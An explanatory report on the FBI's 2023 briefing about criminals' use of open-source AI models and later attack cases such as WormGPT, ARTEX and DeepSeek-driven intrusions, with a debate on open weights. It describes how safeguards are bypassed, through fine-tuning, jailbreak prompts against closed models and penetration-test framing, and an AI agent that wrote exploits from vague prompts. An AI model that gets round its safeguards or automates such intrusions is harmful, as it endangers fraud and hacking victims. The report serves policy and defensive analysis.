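# The FBI's July 2023 briefing on criminals' use of open-source AI models

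## What FBI officials told reporters on 28 July 2023

On Friday 28 July 2023, senior officials of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) briefed reporters by conference call on the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI). They said criminals were using AI to write malicious code, run scams and improve phishing, in which messages trick people into giving up passwords, money or access. Some criminals, they said, were adapting open-source AI models, which anyone can download and change. The officials also said that China and other states were trying to obtain American AI technology.

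The call was a background briefing, so reporters could quote the officials but not name them. Scripps News' *FBI worried about AI and disinformation ahead of the 2024 election* described such calls as rare and reported that the official on the line admitted having done little outreach about AI. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the officials wanted to give the FBI's overall view of the threats and were not reacting to any recent event. AI was in the news, however. Two days earlier, FBI Director Christopher Wray and Bryan Vorndran, head of the bureau's cyber division, had given speeches in Atlanta that touched on AI and China. Earlier in July, seven large AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

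### Open and closed models

A trained AI model consists of weights, the numbers it has learned, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that takes in text through an interface such as a chat window, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. OpenAI's ChatGPT works this way, and OpenAI can watch how people use it and close their accounts. The developer of an open model publishes the complete weights, a description of the model's design and enough code to run it on any input. The FBI and most reporters called such models "open-source". According to Tom's Hardware's *FBI: AI Makes it Easier for Hackers to Generate Attacks*, the newest prominent one at the time was Meta's Llama 2.

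Developers add safeguards, meaning training and filters intended to make a model refuse harmful requests. Users of a closed model can try to get around these safeguards with prompts but cannot change the model itself. Users of an open model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen data to change what it does, and this can remove the refusals. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists two other differences, both of which matter to police. A developer can stop new downloads of an open model but cannot recall existing copies. By default, the developer also does not see what people do with those copies, especially on their own machines, so an investigator may find that no company has a record of what a suspect asked the model.

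### The claims

The official's broadest claim was that AI lets people with little skill do what used to take training. It had "significantly reduced some technical barriers", the official said, so people with limited experience could write malicious code and carry out low-level attacks. The official said AI also helped skilled attackers develop malware, devise new attacks and deliver them more convincingly, though it was still imperfect at generating code. Two news reports quote this passage slightly differently. *FBI: Hackers Use AI for Sextortion, Explosives, Bad Websites* (Novinson, 2023), published by the trade outlet GovInfoSecurity, puts the word "simultaneously" at the start of the sentence about skilled attackers. The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks* puts it at the end of the sentence about novices, which then seems to describe them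 doing two things at once. This difference is minor, but the reports differ in substance elsewhere.

Fox News quoted the official most fully on phishing and malicious code. The official called AI a "force multiplier" for criminals, who were using it to write malware and more believable phishing emails, to help with insider trading and securities fraud, and to attack weak points in AI systems. A phishing email works when the reader mistakes it for a real message from a bank or a colleague, and a language model can write fluent text tailored to each target, without the clumsy phrasing that once gave such emails away. A user can also describe a program in ordinary words, then test and correct the code the model drafts. None of the outlets explained how AI would help with insider trading. Two discussed polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its own code to evade antivirus software, but neither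 quoted the FBI on it.

Most of the activity the FBI was seeing was fraud and extortion. In CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public*, an official lists ransom demands to family members, invented identities, attempts to get past banks' security checks and schemes to defraud the elderly, and says "that's where we've seen the largest part of the activity". A second Scripps News report, *FBI warns of hackers using artificial intelligence to create malware*, adds that criminals used AI voice generators to impersonate people the victim trusted.

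CyberScoop and Novinson differ on whether the official mentioned open-source tools. CyberScoop's quotation begins "Tools from AI are readily and easily applied to our traditional criminal schemes". Novinson, evidently paraphrasing the same remark, has "a lot of online AI open-source tools" instead of "Tools from AI". If Novinson caught a word that CyberScoop's quotation leaves out, the official was tying the largest part of the activity to open tools rather than to AI in general. The published accounts do not show which version is right, and even "open-source tools" could mean voice-cloning programs as easily as language models.

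The FBI had already warned about extortion in a June 2023 notice, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*. It said that offenders were taking ordinary photographs from social media, turning them into sexual images and threatening to send these to the victim's family and friends. They wanted money, gift cards or real sexual images. As of April 2023, the bureau had seen an increase in such reports, from children as well as adults. The notice is based on victims' complaints, which makes it better evidence than most of what the officials offered on the call, but it contains no figures and does not identify the software.

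The officials also described fraudulent AI-generated websites that carried malware. Some of these "sites or pages", in the words Fox News quotes, had more than a million followers, or "millions" according to VOA. The FBI named no site, but it was investigating them, alerting hosting companies to illegal activity on their platforms, and working on ways to tell synthetic media from real. Followers usually belong to social media pages, so the official may have had in mind something like the case in *Facebook Flooded with Ads and Pages for Fake ChatGPT*, by the security company Check Point. Check Point found a Facebook page with 1.2 million followers that posed as the home of the AI image generator Midjourney. Its links led through two websites, the second offering a free trial, to an installer that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. This match is a guess. If it is right, AI served mainly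 as bait, since Check Point describes criminals exploiting a famous AI brand and does not report that a model built the pages.

The remarks about open models come mostly from Novinson's account. The official said the spread of AI allowed criminals to train and develop their own models at home, for little or no money and without the safeguards that larger companies put in place. Hackers with more technical skill had "modified, developed or otherwise adjusted" open models to suit their needs. The claim about training is hard to believe if taken literally. Wray had said in Atlanta that building models requires "cutting-edge innovation" and "lots of data", and nobody was training a competitive language model from scratch on a home computer in 2023. A hobbyist could, however, download an open model and fine-tune it cheaply, and the official was probably describing that or conflating it with training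 from scratch.

The technology magazine PCMag went further and reported that hackers preferred free, customizable open-source tools, according to Tom's Guide's *FBI just issued new warning over AI malware attacks*. That is a much stronger claim than saying hackers used them. To support it, the bureau would need some idea of how often criminals chose open models over ChatGPT and similar services, and no outlet reported any such comparison. Tom's Hardware quotes the official's forecast that as adoption and "democratization" of AI models continued, "these trends will increase".

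Criminals had also tried models for sale on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through software that hides their identity. The official told reporters that these models offered capabilities that the open models of large legitimate companies did not. Tom's Guide adds that sellers charged a fee. Tom's Hardware mentions WormGPT, a subscription chatbot for hackers, but the example is its writer's, not the FBI's. Such a product may be a fine-tuned open model or a disguised way of accessing a closed one, and the official's remark fits either. Officials also said that extremists and other offenders had asked AI models for information about explosives, in some cases successfully.

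The officials also said foreign states were targeting US companies, universities and government research facilities for algorithms, data expertise, computing infrastructure and, above all, people. They called American talent "one of the most desirable aspects" of the AI supply chain. Novinson also listed training data and model weights among the targets. The methods ranged from hacking to recruitment and lawful investment in American firms. The officials said China wanted the technology both to advance its own AI programs and to run influence operations, and that they were watching for such use in the 2024 presidential election. VOA reported that China denied the allegations. A state can download the weights of an open model, so the concern about stolen weights applies to closed models. CyberScoop reported that the White House had given AI firms defensive briefings as they moved away from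 open models.

### How the coverage differed

Reporters on the same call came away with different stories, and most of them left open models out.

| Outlet | What the report led on | What it attributed to the FBI about open models |
|---|---|---|
| Novinson (GovInfoSecurity) | Criminal misuse | Criminals train their own models and modify open ones |
| Tom's Guide | Malware and scams | Hackers prefer free, customizable tools (relayed from PCMag) |
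| Tom's Hardware | Malware and phishing | A concern about open models, with no model named |
| VOA | China's acquisition of US technology | Nothing |
| CyberScoop | Threats to AI companies and researchers | Nothing |
| The Record | Foreign adversaries' use of AI | Nothing |
| Fox News | AI as a tool for criminals | Nothing |
| Scripps News | The 2024 election | Nothing |

Five of the eight outlets covered the briefing as one about China, elections or cybercrime in general and did not mention the remarks on open models. This suggests that the subject took up a small part of the call. It does not cast doubt on Novinson's account, which is detailed and quotes the official at length on related points.

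According to The Record, the official named two main risks, "misuse of AI" and "model misalignment", and used the second term to mean tilting AI software toward undesirable results during its development or deployment. AI researchers normally use "misalignment" for a system whose goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended, even if nobody has tampered with it. The FBI's sense is closer to what security specialists call an adversarial attack. Fox News quotes the official on such attacks, including "poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. A reader who took "misalignment" in its usual sense would mistake the bureau's warning about tampering for a warning about AI systems going wrong by themselves.

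### The evidence the officials offered

The officials did not name any open model that criminals had used. Tom's Hardware called this perhaps wise, and there is a case for discretion, since a police warning can also advertise what it warns about. But without a name, nobody outside the bureau could examine the model and see whether it gave criminals anything that ChatGPT or a search engine would not.

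The official also did not give The Record specific examples of AI-assisted hacking, and said that the bureau had not brought any AI-related cases to court. Fox News reported more narrowly that the official knew of no prosecutions over the fake websites. The official may have answered two different questions, or the two reporters may have understood one answer differently. Yet VOA quoted an official saying that "the bulk of the caseload that we're seeing now" involved criminals using AI models in their traditional schemes.

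An FBI case is an investigation, so the bureau can have a caseload without any court cases. The FBI explains in its answers to common questions that it gives its evidence to federal prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges. Prosecutors then usually take the evidence to a grand jury, a panel of 23 citizens who issue an indictment if they find probable cause. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Rhode Island's *Frequently Asked Questions*, officials must keep these proceedings secret, including the existence of the investigation, until an indictment follows. Agents could therefore have had many AI-related investigations open in July 2023 with nothing on the public record, or they could have had few. "The bulk" is a share of an unstated total, so it indicates that ordinary criminals outnumbered other kinds of suspect in the AI-related work, but not how much of that work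 there was.

The official's statement that no AI-related case had reached court was wrong if read broadly. On 4 May 2023, twelve weeks before the call, a federal jury in Charlotte convicted the child psychiatrist David Tatum of producing, transporting and possessing child sexual abuse material, in a case the FBI had investigated. The trial evidence showed that he had used a web-based AI application to turn photographs of clothed children into sexual images, according to *Charlotte Child Psychiatrist Is Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of North Carolina. Prosecutors generally charge the underlying offence and not the tool, so charges can also hide the role of AI. None of the three counts against Tatum mentions AI, and he had also secretly filmed a child, so an official who was thinking of hacking and fraud, or of cases in which AI was central,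 might not have counted his case.

The week's one concrete malware example came from Wray's speech in Atlanta, and it involved a closed model. He said a user on the dark web had created malicious code with ChatGPT and then taught other cybercriminals to use it to recreate known types of malware. He called this "just the tip of the iceberg". His description closely resembles a case in Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), though neither Wray nor Check Point has drawn the connection. On 29 December 2022 a member of a hacking forum posted a program, written with ChatGPT, that looked for twelve common types of file on a victim's computer, copied and compressed them, and sent them to a server. Check Point's analysts confirmed that it did what its author said and judged it basic, since it sent the stolen files without encryption. They thought the author, who already had some skill, was showing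 less capable criminals what they could do.

If this was Wray's case, it supports the claim about lower barriers reasonably well for simple tools. It has no bearing on open models, because ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could review the requests and shut the account. No outlet reported that the officials on the Friday call gave an example of a criminal downloading a model, altering it and using it against someone.

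## How criminals use open models, and how much they rely on them

In the officials' account, a criminal downloads an open model's weights, adapts the model, runs it privately or sells access to it, and then uses it for crime. Three years after the briefing, the FBI named a hacking tool in use around the world and the family of open models that most often powered it. Attackers clearly use open models now, but in the two best documented cases they sent their requests to a company that ran the model for them, much as a ChatGPT user does, instead of running it themselves.

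### The steps and their costs

Downloading costs almost nothing. Removing a model's safeguards takes some technical skill, and the altered model may perform worse at other tasks.

The main benefit of running a model privately is freedom from a company's monitoring, but the main drawback is that it requires a powerful enough computer. By April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released two open models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. According to ModemGuides' *DeepSeek V4 Released* (2026), V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters (another word for weights) and, even after heavy compression, needs either an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory or several graphics processors. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and is too large for home equipment. Some models fit on an ordinary laptop, but they are generally worse at writing code and at staying on track during long tasks.

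Most people who want to use a large open model therefore pay someone to host it, often the developer. Hosted open models can be cheap. PromptArmor's *Identifying international model use in third party vendors* (2026) gives list prices for 9 August 2026, per million tokens (fragments of words). DeepSeek charged $0.14 for text sent to V4 Flash and $0.28 for text it produced, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5. A criminal who pays a host avoids buying hardware but gives up privacy, because the host can log requests and close accounts.

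### WormGPT and similar services

Criminals who know how to set up a model can also sell access to people who don't. The best-known example from 2023 is WormGPT, which the security company SlashNext publicised about two weeks before the FBI's call. SlashNext reported that WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open model the research collective EleutherAI released in 2021, and that its seller claimed to have trained it on data about malware. When SlashNext asked for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice, WormGPT wrote a persuasive one. GPT-J was much weaker than ChatGPT, so buyers were mainly paying for a model that wouldn't refuse their requests.

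Many rival services did not use an open model. *Malla* (Lin, Cui, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious services built on language models and identified eight underlying models. Some services used open models without safeguards, including Pygmalion-13B and a version of Llama 2. Others sent customers' requests to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, inside prompts designed to get past the safeguards. The researchers collected 182 of these prompts. Customers might not have known which kind of service they were buying.

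Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) describes underground markets that still offered both sellers' own models and jailbroken closed models, which sellers had found prompts to get past the safeguards of. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that the threat intelligence company Flashpoint analyzed 3.9 petabytes of material from the first half of the year, mostly from illicit forums, encrypted channels and attackers' infrastructure. Flashpoint found more than 22 million posts that mentioned criminal AI toolkits, and concluded that criminals were privately running custom language models with the safeguards removed.

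This comes closest to the chain the officials described, since hardly any criminals could afford to build a custom model without starting from an open one. But a count of posts measures talk and advertising, not how many people run such a model or what they have done with it.

### The FBI's ARTEX alert

The FBI's warning of 13 November 2026 was far more specific than the one in 2023. *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) concerns an agent framework, software that lets a model plan and carry out many steps with tools. The developer said ARTEX was for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses.

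A user gives ARTEX a goal in ordinary language and then has little to do. The framework turns the goal into commands and divides the work among specialised agents, which scan the target, look for weak points, break in, move through the network and copy data. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one. The options in the alert include closed models such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT, and a group the FBI calls "open-source or Chinese-origin": DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. That grouping is loose, since Grok comes from the American company xAI.

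According to the FBI, attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in ten sectors, including finance, government, healthcare and defence. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The methods were mostly familiar, such as stolen passwords and common flaws in web applications. ARTEX was especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and the servers behind mobile apps. Its traffic is noisy enough to set off alarms, but defenders have little time to respond.

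The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once, a much stronger version of the 2023 claim about lower barriers. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes a post in which the bureau explained its timing and described attackers using AI "to run familiar techniques at machine speed".

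The alert highlights two campaigns. In one, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, attackers compromised a backup service from the software company ConnectWise. According to the FBI's document, this enabled access to more than 2,250 of the service's customer accounts. The copy of the alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), posted on 19 November, instead refers to "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. The FBI appears to have edited the sentence, and the difference matters because an attempted sign-in may fail.

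ARTEX spread quickly after its developer, who goes by Autumn-27, put it on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in July. The developer took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) that the developer also promised not to release any more public versions. Other people had copies by the time it was removed, and the FBI found modified versions, archived copies and a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, still in circulation.

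Researchers have tried to measure how widely ARTEX has spread by counting its publicly reachable control pages, or consoles. Working for the internet-scanning company Censys, Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, counted 1,465 computers with such a console on 5 November. A week later, the FBI's alert put the number of consoles at over 1,600. In December, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported 8,427, nine in ten of which had first appeared after the developer removed the code. These figures can't be read as numbers of attackers, because some consoles presumably belong to legitimate testers, one user may appear at several internet addresses, and the counts miss consoles behind firewalls. Still, people clearly kept installing the code after the developer withdrew it.

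The FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX installations and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It attributed this to the models' balance of capabilities, relatively low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" when a user presented the work as penetration testing. If the FBI is right about the guardrails, these attackers had little need to adapt the model, the step that the officials stressed in 2023, because it came with few safeguards to remove.

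The finding is informative, but the evidence for it is limited. The alert does not include the number of installations examined or DeepSeek's share of them. The FBI cites two sources for the finding, one of which it also cites for the South Korean thefts, so the finding may rest largely on one well-documented attacker. DeepSeek's model was also popular with other users. In spring 2026, V4 Flash became the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to VentureBeat's *How DeepSeek’s radical architecture is shattering Silicon Valley’s token moat*. Attackers may have chosen it largely for the same reasons as ordinary programmers.

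The bureau widened the warning on 5 December. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks. These attacks had hit several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the label US agencies now use for AI. The FBI listed 102 internet addresses tied to the activity and urged organisations to let their systems revoke stolen credentials and isolate machines automatically, with staff reviewing the response afterwards.

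### Who ran the models

Reports on these attacks tend to confuse open-source frameworks, open models and hosted services that run open models. ARTEX is an open-source framework, even when its users connect it to a closed model such as Claude. DeepSeek's Flash is an open model. DeepSeek's paid interface is a hosted service that runs an open model, so the company can monitor its customers and cut them off, as OpenAI can. Attackers escape that control only if they run the weights themselves or find a host that does not care about misuse. One therefore has to know where the model ran to judge how much openness mattered in an attack.

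There is a partial answer for the South Korean banks. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) appeared on 7 October, after the security company found infrastructure linked to the campaign. The attacker had left folders containing ARTEX settings and records of AI sessions open to the internet. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) relays CrowdStrike's main findings. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, which the attacker "likely accessed" through a reseller of model access.

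So the attacker was probably a paying customer. The model's openness might still have mattered if the reseller hosted its own copy of the weights. If the reseller forwarded requests to DeepSeek, the attack would have worked the same way with a closed model that was equally cheap and permissive. CrowdStrike's description of the seller as a likely "proxy/reseller" fits forwarding somewhat better than hosting.

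Resellers give an attacker some distance from the model's developer, but according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, they collect their users' requests and sell the logs, and customers may not get the model they pay for. In a test by the German research centre CISPA, a reseller's "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 percent on a set of medical questions, while the model on Google's own service scored almost 84 percent.

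The same case shows how easily a closed model can be credited or blamed for work done with other models. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reported that the hacker had used ARTEX and Claude. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) more precisely named "Claude Code". Claude Code is Anthropic's program for coding with AI, and users can connect it to other companies' models. In at least some of this attacker's sessions, it ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Bot Mutiny pointed out that the published account doesn't identify the model used in the other sessions.

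The second case involves a lone Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the campaign on 30 July 2026. The operator used the messaging app Telegram to instruct Hermes Agent, another open-source framework, which used a DeepSeek model to choose targets and write code. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) has a sentence that reads as if Hermes Agent were a DeepSeek model, an example of the confusion between framework and model. In this case the access route is certain, because the operator's settings pointed to DeepSeek's own hosted service.

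Unit 42's count of more than 460 targets combines the agent's attempts with the operator's manual ones. In the one agent session Unit 42 recovered, the model first looked for a known flaw in a program called Langflow, but the only vulnerable installation it found lacked a setting the attack needed. It then switched to n8n, a more widely used program, sampled about 100 of some 25,000 Chinese systems, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attacks failed because the forms they depended on required a login. Unit 42 said the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting analysis in minutes, which seems too high an estimate given that it probed only about 40 addresses.

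The operator did all the confirmed damage manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. When the operator told the agent to start a file server, the agent started it in the home folder, which exposed the operator's tools, keys and target lists to Unit 42.

The operator had tried closed models too. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls likely pushed the operator toward DeepSeek. If so, the case is good evidence that attackers move to a more permissive provider when a strict one blocks them. It is weaker evidence about open weights, because DeepSeek could have refused the requests and closed the account too. Nationality may also explain the choice, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China.

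In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, the security engineer Vehent (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from the ARTEX attacks, arguing that closing accounts stops working once attackers run open models on their own infrastructure, because no provider is left to notice them. This is true of attackers who do so, but CrowdStrike's finding about the reseller suggests that the bank attacker did not. Vehent's better example comes from Google's threat researchers, who saw a China-linked group install open models inside cloud accounts it had hacked, so it didn't need its own hardware. The South Korean security company Genians also found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had used or experimented with locally run models.

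| Case | Model | How the attackers reached it |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks, 2026 (CrowdStrike) | DeepSeek v4.1-flash | Probably through a reseller |
| Operator in Zhuhai, 2026 (Unit 42) | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own hosted service |
| Russian malware used against Ukraine, 2025 (Google, cited by Vehent) | Qwen2.5-Coder | Hosted access through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models |
| China-linked group in hacked cloud accounts (Google, cited by Vehent) | Open models, unnamed | Ran them on victims' computers |
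| Kimsuky (Genians) | Local models, unnamed | Ran them privately, at least as a trial |

These cases are not a representative sample, because they include only uses that came to light, and private use is the hardest kind to discover. CrowdStrike and Unit 42 learned which models the two attackers they investigated had used only because both attackers had left their files exposed.

Deccan Chronicle's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story from August, reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, said DeepSeek's models were popular with hackers in China for their performance and because users can customise them. Customisation is an advantage of open weights, and this is some of the more direct evidence that attackers value it. But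 TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, and the groups may have stepped up their attacks for other reasons too. The groups are also state-affiliated, while the officials' 2023 remarks about open models concerned criminals.

### The evidence for closed models

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models demanded so much expertise and computing power. That contradicts a 2023 Tom's Guide article, which relayed PCMag's claim that hackers prefer open tools. The obstacles Walton described apply to people who run a model themselves, but hardly to those who use a hosted DeepSeek model at a fraction of Claude's price. Walton spoke in the month ARTEX came out, before anyone had reported attacks with it, so hackers' choice of models may have changed since.

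Other researchers have found plenty of closed-model use. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed records of prompts that attackers typed into Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and the coding program Cursor. The security team at Cisco Talos collected the records from the attackers' own computers, so they are unusually direct evidence. However, the analysis covered cloud-based AI, so it cannot show how many attackers used local models instead. A record from Claude Code also does not prove that Claude was answering, as the South Korean case shows. In February, The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported CrowdStrike's finding that Famous Chollima, a North Korean group whose criminal activity doubled in 2025, used ChatGPT and Gemini.

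None of these researchers measured what share of attackers use each kind of model, and the available evidence probably overstates the share who use closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own records for abuse and publish what they find, but nobody has such records for a model running on a criminal's own machine.

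## The response to the FBI's claim about open models

The officials' remarks about open models drew little public response, but two of the outlets that reported them added their own views. Tom's Hardware argued that such models could no longer be contained once developers had released them, and that better hardware would let anyone with a private copy improve it. Tom's Guide suggested that the companies behind the models could add safeguards or require users to register first.

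Meta had already tried something close to registration. In February 2023 it released LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, only to researchers it had approved. Within days anyone could download the full model from BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Registration can work for a hosted service because its owner can refuse access at each visit, but a single approved user can defeat it for a downloadable model by sharing a copy. Tom's Hardware therefore had the stronger argument.

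No open-model developer, researcher or civil liberties group is known to have replied to the briefing. One may have, but the officials proposed no restriction, so critics had little to answer.

People were already arguing about open models that summer for other reasons. On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask what the company had done to assess the risks before releasing LLaMA (U.S. Senate, 2023). They reported that LLaMA wrote a note from someone posing as a son in trouble who needed money, while ChatGPT refused. They also granted that open access helps outsiders find and fix weaknesses and keeps a few companies from dominating the field. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst quoted in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, called the letter a "nasty gram" and a threat to open source.

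Meta released its next model more freely. On 18 July, ten days before the FBI's call, Meta (2023) made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use and argued that openness was safer, because outside developers could test the model and help fix its problems. Three days later, Meta and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, which included treating model weights as core intellectual property, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). But FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that the security pledge concerned "unreleased and proprietary" weights. Meta could therefore sign it without withdrawing Llama 2.

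### The case for limits

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a contrasting case involving closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The government lifted its restrictions on Mythos over the following weeks, after a review of the safeguards, according to FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic’s Mythos as a law enforcement challenge*. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have achieved very little, because existing copies would have kept working. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues against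 a ban but acknowledges that private copies also escape monitoring and that users can often remove their safeguards.

Releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than withholding a harmless one, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a released one. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) concludes that developers should not open-source a highly capable model, "at least not initially", if its risks are extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. It also examines other ways of sharing models that keep some of those benefits. The lack of examples on the FBI's call does little to weaken this argument, which does not rely on criminals having already done serious harm with open models. The argument does require that someone can tell before release which models are that dangerous.

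The case has become more pressing as open models have improved. Hedlin cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which estimated that in July 2026 the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that lag holds, a company that restricts a dangerous closed model keeps the model's abilities from criminals for about half a year. Supporters of limits can conclude that someone must also stop the open model that catches up. Their opponents can reply that half a year gives defenders time to find and fix many of the security flaws first.

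### The case for openness

Keeping weights private has not prevented misuse. The senators' own letter cited the use of ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described an attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and got past the safeguards of two leading companies. The attacker gave Claude vague prompts, and the model looked for exposed services, wrote code to exploit them and collected data.

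But the same article's writer thinks the attacker could now automate as much with Qwen 3.6, an open model, on a local machine. If so, closing the models would no longer prevent this kind of attack, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have a chance to notice it. Advocates of openness can argue from this that restrictions come too late, while advocates of limits can argue that the companies' monitoring is worth protecting.

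Defenders gain from open models too. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint statement by technology companies and industry groups dated 24 July 2026, argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and warns that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. With an open model, a hospital or bank can search its own systems for flaws without sending sensitive code to another company. Researchers can also study the model's behaviour directly. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that only the owner of closed software can find and fix its flaws from the inside, while attackers with AI are getting better at finding them from the outside.

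The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They include CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated the South Korean bank thefts, which suggests that investigating such attacks does not necessarily turn people against open models. But many signatories also have a financial interest. AI News points out that Nvidia, IBM and Dell sell more computing when more models are available. The number of signatories is uncertain. Nvidia's copy lists 25, while Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counts 32, including OpenAI, which is not on Nvidia's list.

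Meta and the joint statement both rely on a comparison with open-source software that is weaker than it looks. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers publish a fix and users have a reason to install it. If a prompt makes an open model help with fraud, the developer can correct the next version, but a fraudster has every reason to keep using the old one. Openness helps developers build safer models in the future, but it does little about the copies criminals already have.

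### Marginal risk

Criminals who use open models might have done as much damage without them, so evidence of their use doesn't show that the models make crime worse. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what existing tools already allow. An analyst following their six-step method identifies the threat, establishes how large it would be without open models, assesses how well existing defences cope, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers applied this method to published work on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk.

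Suppose a criminal plans to send phishing emails to 10,000 people. All the numbers below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

| | No AI | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 10,000 | 6,000, before the provider closes the account | 10,000 |
| Share of recipients who give up a password | 0.5% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Victims | 50 | 120 | 180 |

A police force that recorded only the outcome would report 180 victims of a campaign that used an open model. The marginal risk is smaller: 130 victims if the criminal would otherwise have used no AI, and 60 if they would have used a closed model. If half of these criminals would have used a closed model and half no AI, the average marginal risk is 180 − (0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 50), or 95 victims per campaign.

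Small changes in the assumptions can change the results a great deal. If the provider of the closed model never notices the campaign, all 10,000 emails go out and the criminal gets 200 victims, more than with the open model. If email filters stop nine out of ten messages of every kind, open models add only 6 victims compared with closed ones. A criminal who uses an open model through a hosted service that watches for abuse belongs in the middle column. But people might also use a cheap, permissive model to run campaigns they would not otherwise have attempted, and a comparison of single campaigns would not count those.

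The officials' remarks in 2023 put some criminals in the right-hand column but supplied almost none of the numbers.

Some researchers made part of the comparison. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, compared AI with existing hacking tools. It judged that AI could help both skilled and unskilled attackers write convincing phishing messages, and its experiment suggested that novices could produce working code faster with AI. It was less worried about skilled hackers, because language models did not seem better than existing tools at finding vulnerabilities. That finding is out of date, since Anthropic's Mythos has found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system. The study also compared AI with no AI, rather than open models with closed ones, so it doesn't show how much of the added risk comes from open weights.

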